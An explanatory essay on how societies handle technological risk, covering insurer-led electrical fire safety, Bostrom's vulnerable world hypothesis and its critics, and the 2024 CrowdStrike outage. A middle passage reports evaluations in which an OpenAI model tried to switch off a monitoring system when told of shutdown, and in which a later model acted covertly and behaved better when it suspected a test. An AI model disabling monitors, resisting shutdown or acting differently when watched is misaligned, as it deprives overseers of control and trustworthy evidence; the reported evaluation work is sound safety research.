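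Crawford does not expect this to be easy. At first nobody guessed that X-rays were harmful, because people cannot see or feel them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned early on that bacteria could evolve resistance, and doctors overprescribed antibiotics anyway. Crawford says that prediction becomes impossible beyond some point. He therefore also wants broad protections, such as drugs that work against many kinds of virus, and would accept narrow or temporary bans, for example on experiments that try to make pathogens more dangerous.

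One reader recommended Wildavsky's case for learning by trial and error. Crawford replied that he largely agreed with it, but that nobody can learn or recover from an existential catastrophe, so the worse the risk, the more people need to plan in advance. That exception also limits what his own histories can show, because if the potential damage grows with human power, a record of repairing small early accidents is weaker evidence about later ones. After reading the comments, he revised the essay to call safety a "dimension" of progress instead of a "part", and added a discussion of how safety trades off against other goals. The new wording makes it clearer that one dimension can improve while another gets worse.

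### Power and wisdom

The philosopher John K. Davis had raised a similar worry in *Is technology actually making things better?* (Crawford and Davis, 2020), a debate with Crawford on the website Pairagraph. Davis argued that technology makes people more powerful but not wiser, and that they would need to put the common good ahead of selfish and short-term gains.

Crawford (2020) answered that a fair assessment must include the risks that technology has reduced. He argued that a medieval peasant who had lost his crops to blight and a child to cholera would laugh at modern worries and gladly change places with us. But he agreed with Davis about the gap between power and wisdom. Davis accepted that technology had probably done more good than harm, but did not think this showed what it would do next. Davis traced the problem to human biology, which limits how altruistic, cooperative and far-sighted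 people can be.

In The Roots of Progress' *The growing gap between our power and our wisdom*, Crawford summarizes his last reply, which was that people should blame philosophy for failing to supply wisdom, not technology for supplying power. He criticized Davis, a professional philosopher, for offering no way to improve matters, and wrote that he himself was not an optimist but, "even more adamantly," not a defeatist.

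Blaming philosophy doesn't narrow the gap, and refusing to give up is not evidence that the effort will succeed. Crawford could have given a better answer by pointing to the insurers. They did not become wiser or more altruistic in the 1890s, and Brearley says outside pressure, not altruism, pushed them into fire prevention. They paid for the fires, so they gained by preventing them. Institutions can sometimes get careful behaviour out of ordinary self-interest, so safety need not wait for human nature to improve, though this leaves open when the approach works.

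### What made repair possible, and whether AI offers the same chance

Electrical accidents were small enough for society to survive and study. The fires in the insurance journal's count for 1900 cost about $8,600 on average, and together roughly 4% of what all fires had cost the country the year before. Most AI failures so far, such as false answers and faulty code, have been similarly limited in harm. Bostrom's argument concerns technologies whose first disaster would leave no chance to try again, and Crawford's concession about power is consistent with advanced AI being one of them.

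Investigators could also find the causes, although fires often destroyed the evidence and insurers suspected electricity in some very large ones without being able to prove it. A bad wire behaved the same way on a test bench as behind a wall in any city, so engineers could reproduce the fault, change the design and check that the fault had gone.

AI developers have a harder time because a system's abilities come from training on enormous amounts of data, and they usually cannot trace harmful behaviour to one faulty part. So they test the system's behaviour, as Crawford notes in comparing outside testers with UL. Besides the checks for scheming, OpenAI tested whether its o1 model would advise people on committing crimes, carry out cyberattacks, help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or copy itself to another computer. Outside experts also looked for dangers that nobody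 had listed. Apollo Research, an outside group, found that o1 tried to switch off a monitoring system in about 5% of trials in which it had a strong goal and had read that its operators would shut it down.

OpenAI has replaced o1 several times since, and testers have moved towards longer exercises in which a model uses tools and acts on its own. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained a later model, o3, not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. However, references to possibly being in a test became more common in the model's written reasoning, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

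Insurers stood to lose money from electrical fires, and the National Board, which had 104 member companies in 1896, could spread the cost of research among them. Smog had no comparable group working to reduce it. Millions of people each suffered a little from it, while the companies able to fix it would have had to pay for the repair, so little changed until governments made clean engines a condition of selling cars.

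AI developers have some incentive to prevent failures, because they lose customers and face lawsuits when their products fail visibly, but much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on people who are not their customers. Some businesses are trying to copy the insurers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, sells insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard and audits. Later that year, though, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI losses from business policies.

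Insurers can play this role only if they can afford the losses. In October 1905 engineers working for the National Board warned that "San Francisco has violated all underwriting traditions and precedents by not burning up". Six months later an earthquake started fires across the city and broke the water mains, and about 25,000 buildings burned. Claims of roughly $220 million wiped out everything American fire insurers had earned from underwriting since 1860, and about twenty companies suspended business. Insurance works best when accidents happen separately, but a flaw in an AI system used by thousands of companies could produce all its claims in the same week.

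The insurers also had time. Fourteen years passed between their emergency meeting and the first UL labels, and UL and the manufacturers took five years to agree on a standard for rubber-covered wire, according to Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49.00*. They could take this long because electricity spread slowly. Only about 8% of American homes had it in 1907, a quarter of a century after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. By contrast, ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release in late 2022. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024 and o3 the following April, so testers had about four months with one model before they had to start on the next.

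## Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of easily made nuclear weapons

Bad wiring burned one building at a time, so the fire insurers had years to learn from small disasters. Bostrom asks what would have happened if an invention had left no time to learn.

Bostrom starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who read in a newspaper on 12 September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom splits others. A bomb based on this reaction turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets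 of glass.

In this story Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret. Other physicists have little reason to stop publishing unless he explains why they should, and explaining would spread the secret. Perhaps he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The dismissed physicists would wonder what the ban was for, and some would work it out. One might show off by telling a colleague, and another might publish because he opposed the ban. If 1,000 people knew the secret and each had a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that all of them kept it would be about one in 23,000.

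Governments could then try to get rid of the materials. Society could not do without metal, but governments could confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Meanwhile, people acting out of hatred, greed, madness or curiosity would destroy many cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can build a bomb, and the survivors' descendants still remember how to build one when they learn to make glass and electricity again.

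The difficulty of making nuclear weapons was not obvious in advance. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so a bomb's main expense is not the energy. Experts also overestimated the difficulty. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off.

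### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bertrand Russell arguably voiced an early form of the idea in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, according to the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

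Bostrom's hypothesis is that if people keep developing technology, they will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough from its "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output lasting more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than twice the share that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza killed in total. He sets the threshold well short of extinction because he is asking how bad a disaster must be to justify drastic prevention, and many people who dislike surveillance would accept it to avoid losing whole regions.

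The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the way the world is now organized, and it has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are at stake.
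- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Well-run countries meet this description too. They all forbid murder, and murders still happen in them.

Civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true. It becomes vulnerable when someone discovers the dangerous technique, and it stops being vulnerable if people find affordable protection. Until they find it, a society could prevent the disaster by changing one of the three features.

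### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes the types by who does the damage and why.

| Type | Who does the damage | Why they do it | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups | Many people have the means, and a few want destruction | Easily made nuclear weapons |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | Each has a strong incentive to use its power destructively | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
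| 2b | A great many ordinary people | Each gains by doing slight harm | Much worse global warming |
| 0 | Responsible people who intend no harm | They do not know about a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A technology can create a Type-1 vulnerability with limited destructive power if it is easy enough to use, or despite being hard to use if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could spend the year making a germ that killed billions after a single release, one successful group would be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today, would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. He has no survey to support the figure, but if it were twenty times too high, there would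 still be 400.

A Type-2a vulnerability can arise even if only a few states have the weapons. By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect some of its nuclear missiles, especially those on submarines, to survive an attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, warheads easy to destroy and launches hard to detect. In a crisis, each side would then have feared annihilation if it waited, which could have started a war. The real situation may have been closer to this than strategists believed, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when American forces knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

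Scholars disagree about how much luck it took to avoid nuclear war during the Cold War. One estimate that Bostrom cites, based on near misses, puts the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers below 50%. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger was always very low.

To illustrate a Type-2b vulnerability, Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world faced 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. Each driver would add almost nothing to the disaster and would still have a reason to drive. He also imagines a private action that saves people a small part of their annual income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt enough people. If everyone became twice as altruistic and required a 2% saving, that would help only if the saving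 were between 1% and 2%.

### Castle Bravo and hidden errors

A Type-0 disaster can happen without malice or rivalry. Bostrom's example is a particle physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and does not stop. Physicists have studied this risk and consider it completely negligible. Bostrom worries that such an analysis can contain a mistake, as one did in 1954.

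In March of that year the United States tested a new kind of thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb contained two isotopes of lithium. Its designers assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction, and they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. But lithium-7 contributed even more energy than lithium-6, and the yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

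Physicists working on the first atomic bomb had relied on a calculation with far more at stake. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The first test, in 1945, showed that the physicists were right. But in a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

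A small chance that a risk calculation is wrong can matter more than the risk it gives. Suppose physicists calculate the risk of an experiment at one in a billion, but one in every thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. If the true risk in those cases is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

Bostrom doesn't regard a burning atmosphere as a clear example of a Type-0 disaster. If the physicists had found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the matter, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Their rivalry with Germany would then have been part of the cause, as in Type 2a. A disaster counts as Type 0 only if the people responsible would have proceeded even without a rival, because they mistakenly thought the benefits exceeded the risks.

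### Four remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours differential technology development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for making bombs easier to build, and he would speed up methods of detecting disease outbreaks. Even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, it helps to have the protection first. But this approach only delays the danger if destruction remains easier than defence.

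Changing motives would work best where a few states hold the destructive power, since it would matter a great deal if those states trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do. It would do little against an easily made weapon. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. Each use of such a weapon might kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, so devastating civilization could take anywhere from one attacker to about 1,200. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, halving is about a third of a step, so it averts roughly a tenth of the possible disasters if the uncertainty covers three steps and a twentieth if it covers six.

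That leaves policing and governance. Threats of punishment cannot deter people who do not care about being caught, so police would have to stop them while they are still preparing. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculates that monitoring everybody would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1% of world output.

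Domestic policing would not prevent a safe first strike, because the states themselves would be the danger. To prevent one, Bostrom thinks the world would need an institution that could order every state to dismantle its weapons and send inspectors to check. Some technologies would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a plague that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

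Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. Everyone understood the nuclear threat during the Cold War, yet the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of negotiation removed only part of the danger. Countries did cooperate to protect the ozone layer, but if someone published a simple way to misuse a new laboratory result, governments might have only hours or days to respond, and nobody could build a surveillance system in that time. He suggests that a state could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he grants that a would-be dictator could then switch it on.

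### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom says his paper offers no judgment on the overall balance of arguments for and against more surveillance and global governance, though readers often take him to be recommending the High-tech Panopticon. He chose the name "freedom tag" to sound Orwellian. He claims that some possible inventions would be impossible to contain without very strong policing, global governance or both, and that this is one reason to strengthen them. The reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, but other considerations may outweigh it. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories and better protection for whistleblowers.

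Bostrom is partly responsible for the misreading. He writes in the paper's summary that a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He discusses the drawbacks only briefly, because he thinks they are already well known. He also writes that anyone able to influence these matters should consider that fundamental changes in policing and governance "may be the only way" to protect civilization in general.

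### Could faster progress supply the antidotes?

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer who shares much of the progress movement's outlook, replied in 2022 that an urn with black balls may also contain their antidotes. Good enough vaccines or masks could stop an engineered germ without anyone watching the laboratories. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, Tabarrok argues, people should draw many balls at once, because a danger and its antidote may come out together. They should also draw quickly, to shorten the time they are exposed.

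Drawing several balls at once only slightly lowers the chance that a black ball comes out before its antidote. If an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote, and people draw at random, the black ball comes out before the antidote 50% of the time when they draw one ball at a time, 49.5% when they draw two, and 45.5% when they draw ten.

Speed is more useful. If the antidote would arrive ten years after the danger, doubling the pace of research cuts the gap to five. But people must also manufacture and distribute the antidote. If that takes another five years at either pace, the total falls only from fifteen years to ten. Defenders may also have to protect nearly everyone, because attackers may need to succeed only once, in one place.

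Tabarrok also estimates how rare black balls must be, given that humanity has survived perhaps a billion inventions. If each batch of 100,000 inventions had a 0.007% chance of containing a black ball, the chance of surviving this long would be about even. He then calculates that if invention keeps accelerating, people might make 3 billion inventions a year by about 2200, and at the same risk per batch humanity would have only a 12% chance of surviving that year. The 0.007% is an upper limit, and the true risk could be far lower or zero. Even so, a record of safe inventions is weak evidence of future safety when the number of inventions is growing so fast.

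Tabarrok's case against the surveillance state is stronger. To keep control, such a state would have to crush dissent, and it would have reason to block harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, including nuclear weapons and AI. Governments have killed tens of millions of their own citizens. They also keep paying wasteful farm subsidies that they have ample power to abolish, because a small group benefits. Tabarrok concludes that a government able to prevent catastrophes might not do so, and might cause one.

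Bostrom shares part of this worry, warning that a world government could become a single point of failure because a bad regime might never let anyone demonstrate a better alternative. Tabarrok's argument shows that surveillance could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent, which is a good reason not to build the panopticon based on a conjecture. But it offers no other defence against a weapon that anyone can make. If vaccines or masks could reliably stop the weapon in time, it would not be a black ball.

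Tabarrok accepts that international agreements and inspections have restrained nuclear weapons without a world state, and he thinks similar measures could do some good for other dangerous technologies. These measures work best when the dangerous material is scarce and easy to track, like plutonium, rather than common, like glass.

### Is destruction getting easier?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is moving towards anything like easily made nuclear weapons. He had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers or the like, as many people in the technology industry say they can.

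Bostrom quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who had plotted the theoretical deadliness of weapons and found that it rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But a nuclear weapon was about as deadly per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

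Kelly's claim is too strong. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner killed 149 other people by flying it into a mountain, and few people acting alone two thousand years ago could have killed so many. Cost also matters less to someone who steals a weapon or takes over a government. According to Bostrom, the plotters of the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases during the coup.

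Still, Hanson is right that people who say the danger is already growing should provide evidence. His point has less force against Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns a sudden discovery. In Bostrom's imaginary 1933, a chart of how many people a lone attacker could kill would have given no warning before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The lack of a rising trend is some evidence that no such discovery is close, but it is weak evidence about what remains to be discovered.

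Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases. Other extreme scenarios, such as a permanent world tyranny, would be reasons for less governance, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters of opposite kinds against each other. He would give priority to improving the quality of governance, so that it brings more benefits and fewer drawbacks.

### Controlling research at its source

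Surveillance and global governance mostly act after someone has made the dangerous discovery. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks controlling the direction of research would make more sense. He objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random, although each technology grows out of others. He proposes a map of possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, on which researchers could mark dangerous branches before anyone reached them. He compares this to the knowledge of a good mechanic, who does not know every detail of a car but knows how the parts fit together and which are likely to fail.

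Bostrom is less fatalistic about research than this criticism suggests. He modifies his metaphor to allow balls with different textures, which give some clue to their colour, and his principle of differential technology development depends on such clues. Ćirković concedes that the mapping could count as a form of the risk assessment Bostrom already mentions, but he proposes doing it systematically and making it a priority.

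A map of possible technologies is least reliable in areas nobody has explored. Ćirković answers sceptics with a list of confident experts who were wrong, among them Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. These errors also show how badly experts can judge which technologies are possible. Rutherford knew more about the atomic nucleus than almost anyone in 1933, and he would have marked nuclear energy as a dead end. But an accurate map would be dangerous, because people looking for a weapon could use it too. Nielsen suspects that something similar has already happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several ambitious people to start what became the leading companies.

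Ćirković also suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many of the people in the apocalyptic residual, those who would want to destroy civilization, so mass surveillance could add to their number. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, for example, the young astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence for his suggestion, and by Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual, doubling it would raise the risk from an easily made weapon by only about 5 or 10%. The suggestion matters more for the period before a weapon becomes easy to make, when only a few specialists could use it and one embittered scientist could determine whether anyone does.

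### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Nielsen spent most of his career trying to speed up science. He long believed that science does good on balance and that society should restrict only obviously harmful applications, such as leaded petrol. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023) he says he now doubts this, because better understanding puts both helpful and destructive technologies within the reach of individuals. He worries about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that are simple to make and could cause a catastrophe. The idea largely overlaps with Bostrom's Type 1, though Nielsen developed much of it before he read Bostrom's paper.

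Nielsen argues that such recipes could exist without anyone suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coating that keeps it from reacting. Fire would be unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, but magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide by taking oxygen from it. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a strong spark and set the deserts alight. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, so the example illustrates how people could be unaware of a danger but isn't evidence of how likely one is on Earth.

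Bostrom also argues that the lack of an accidental catastrophe so far doesn't prove that easy catastrophes are impossible. Accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, but a scientist who understands the material can look directly for the dangerous ones.

Progress writers point out that people have repeatedly found ways to control the dangers they create. Nielsen grants that people did this with acid rain and the ozone hole, and that worse threats have tended to provoke stronger responses. But he doesn't see how they could do it once individuals can easily make a sufficiently powerful weapon, because a response takes time and must reach everyone.

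Nielsen proposes a rough opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. He accepts that many positions lie in between, and that people's intuitions depend on their training. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, so they may find an undiscovered danger easier to believe in than economists do.

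Nielsen also has doubts about the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop, and even if a catastrophe happened, that would not show it had been almost inevitable. He also gave up his early view that the laws of physics determine whether recipes for ruin exist, because danger depends on a society's defenses too. A germ is less dangerous to people who are immune to it, as is fire in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. This supports the progress writers' case, since protective inventions and institutions can turn what would have been a black ball grey.

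Nielsen finds Bostrom's surveillance state extreme and suspects there are other solutions, though he does not say which is most promising. He offers no design of his own, but asks whether anyone could create "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing people at least as much freedom and privacy as they have now. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the average citizen, and has done surprisingly little harm with it. But a system for stopping mass murderers would need to work with people who can make arrests, which Apple cannot do.

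### Which type AI would be

Hanson reads Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a warning that small groups are gaining the power to do enormous harm, which would put AI under Type 1. Nielsen partly shares this worry. He thinks that safe superintelligent systems built by careful people will not help much if malicious people build their own. AI could also be a Type 1 danger indirectly, by helping someone find a recipe for ruin in biology or chemistry.

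Bostrom puts advanced AI under Type 2a in a footnote. He writes that in a race to build superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The physicists who face a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and fear a German bomb are in the same position. Nielsen describes the same trap, in which each participant has an incentive to help build such systems even if doing so creates an enormous risk for everyone.

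States could also face a Type-2a danger from AI without any accident. Bostrom notes that AI, together with better sensors and drones, could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, which would bring back the temptation to strike first. He also considers whether rulers might turn on their own people if AI police and robots removed the fear of revolt and the need for workers that now restrain them. But he thinks such rulers would usually have less motive to do so, since they would be secure and could afford to keep everyone well off. Tabarrok raises a related objection to the panopticon, which is that it would connect an AI system to recordings of everyone on Earth and to armed police.

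AI would count as a Type-0 danger only if its makers would go ahead even without competitors because they wrongly believed the system was safe. If developers would wait as long as they knew their rivals would too, the main problem is the race, and one cautious company cannot solve it alone because a less cautious one may take its place. If they would go ahead anyway, they would not agree to slow down, and safety would depend on someone finding the mistake in time.

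## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and dependence on shared systems

Bostrom's thought experiment concerns one terrible invention, but useful inventions can also endanger people when too many organizations depend on the same one, even without an attack. On Friday 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to computers running Falcon, its software for detecting break-ins. The file crashed Windows machines at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike said that day in *To Our Customers and Partners* (2024) that the cause was a defect in the update, not a cyberattack.

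### One file and 8.5 million crashes

Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and loads early when a computer starts so that it can catch malicious programs before they run. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, but if software in the kernel does the same, Windows stops the whole computer.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own machines, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out data files with rules for recognizing the latest attack methods. It did not release these in stages, and customers could not choose when to receive them.

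In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which programs pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this type listed 21 pieces of data to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. The automated tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st piece, so Falcon never looked for it. The first four rules that CrowdStrike released also accepted any value for that piece.

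On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st item. An automatic checker approved it because the checker relied on the definition, which listed 21 items. Falcon then looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already received it crashed again when they restarted, and technicians generally had to repair each one by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Although that share was small, the disruption was widespread because large organizations that run essential services use CrowdStrike.

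Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw. A spare computer did not help if it also ran Falcon. Suppose a hospital's server fails on 1% of days, and the hospital buys a second one. If the two fail independently, both will be down on one day in 10,000. But if a tenth of each server's failures come from software that both run, both will be down on about one day in 900.

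Choosing the same software as everyone else is still sensible for each buyer. A security company with thousands of customers can detect an attack on one of them and protect the rest within minutes, and a hospital's technicians have only one system to learn. But a buyer has little reason to consider how a failure would affect a city whose hospitals, airport and banks all use the same software.

### Damage and recovery

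Delta and United grounded flights, and British train operators and Delhi's airport reported problems, according to TechRadar's *Global Windows outage plunged banks, airlines, and more into chaos* (2024). One passenger in India posted a picture of a handwritten boarding pass.

The best measurements come from hospitals, because a research team was already scanning American hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. They examined 1,098 interrupted services and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including access to medical scans, health records and fetal monitoring. Among the lost connections to record systems that they could time, the median outage lasted 5.1 hours. About 8% of the interruptions they found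 by scanning network addresses lasted more than two days. They could not tell from the network data whether staff had found ways around the problem or whether any patient came to harm.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. Recovery time also depended on the customer. Delta took much longer to recover than its main rivals and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, because its system for assigning crews to flights could not catch up.

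Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, estimated in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) that the outage disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest American companies and cost them $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The $5.4 billion equals a little over two and a half hours of the 500 companies' revenue. The estimate leaves out smaller and foreign companies and any knock-on losses, and it may be too low even for the companies it covers. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $143 million per airline, but Delta put its own loss at $500 million.

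Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10 to 20% of the total. Insurers who cover so little of an outage's cost have less reason to fund research into prevention than fire insurers had in the 1890s.

### Normal accidents and the fragile world

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to step in. He called these accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

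At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out to show that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling because another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water. Perrow concluded that adding safety devices can make a system more dangerous because each one is another part that can interact with the rest, and his reasoning also applies to Falcon, which was a safety device.

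The CrowdStrike outage fits part of this theory. The mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs did no harm for nearly five months, until it combined with a mistake in the checker and a new kind of rule. The coupling was very tight, because one file reached millions of machines in little more than an hour. But the accident was not inevitable. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a few hundred machines first, it would have seen them crash. It now releases such files in stages.

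Perrow's critics make a similar point about air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Researchers at Berkeley found that constant training and overlapping checks kept serious accidents very rare in both, even though they are complex and tightly coupled. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and the near misses he found gave more support to Perrow. But commercial flying has become much safer since Perrow wrote, so we can't infer much about how many accidents there will be from the claim that they are inevitable.

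David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* he proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He offers this as a fifth kind of vulnerability, alongside Bostrom's four. Harmless inventions can produce it as they accumulate, without any black ball.

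In his simplest model, a system works only if every part works. If each of N parts fails independently with probability F, the whole fails with probability 1 − (1 − F)^N. With 100 parts that each fail in one year out of 1,000, the whole fails in almost one year out of ten. A family farm once depended on a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from neighbours if it lost one. A modern farm and its neighbours may all depend on satellites, specialized chips and distant servers.

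Manheim argues that companies will not spend enough on preventing such failures. A company can lose only what it has, however much its failure costs others, so it spends less on protection than society needs. It may also not know what it depends on. Carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Manheim also suggests that moderate spending on reliability could make matters worse, because if failures become rarer without disappearing, people will build larger and more complicated systems before the next one.

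He says the hypothesis fails if any of its assumptions is false. It assumes that at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less resilient, that people do not become so rich that they can easily afford robustness, and that weaknesses remain hard to find in advance. For fragility to end in collapse, people must also be unable to go back to simpler methods, and failures must either spread from one system to another or strike many systems at once.

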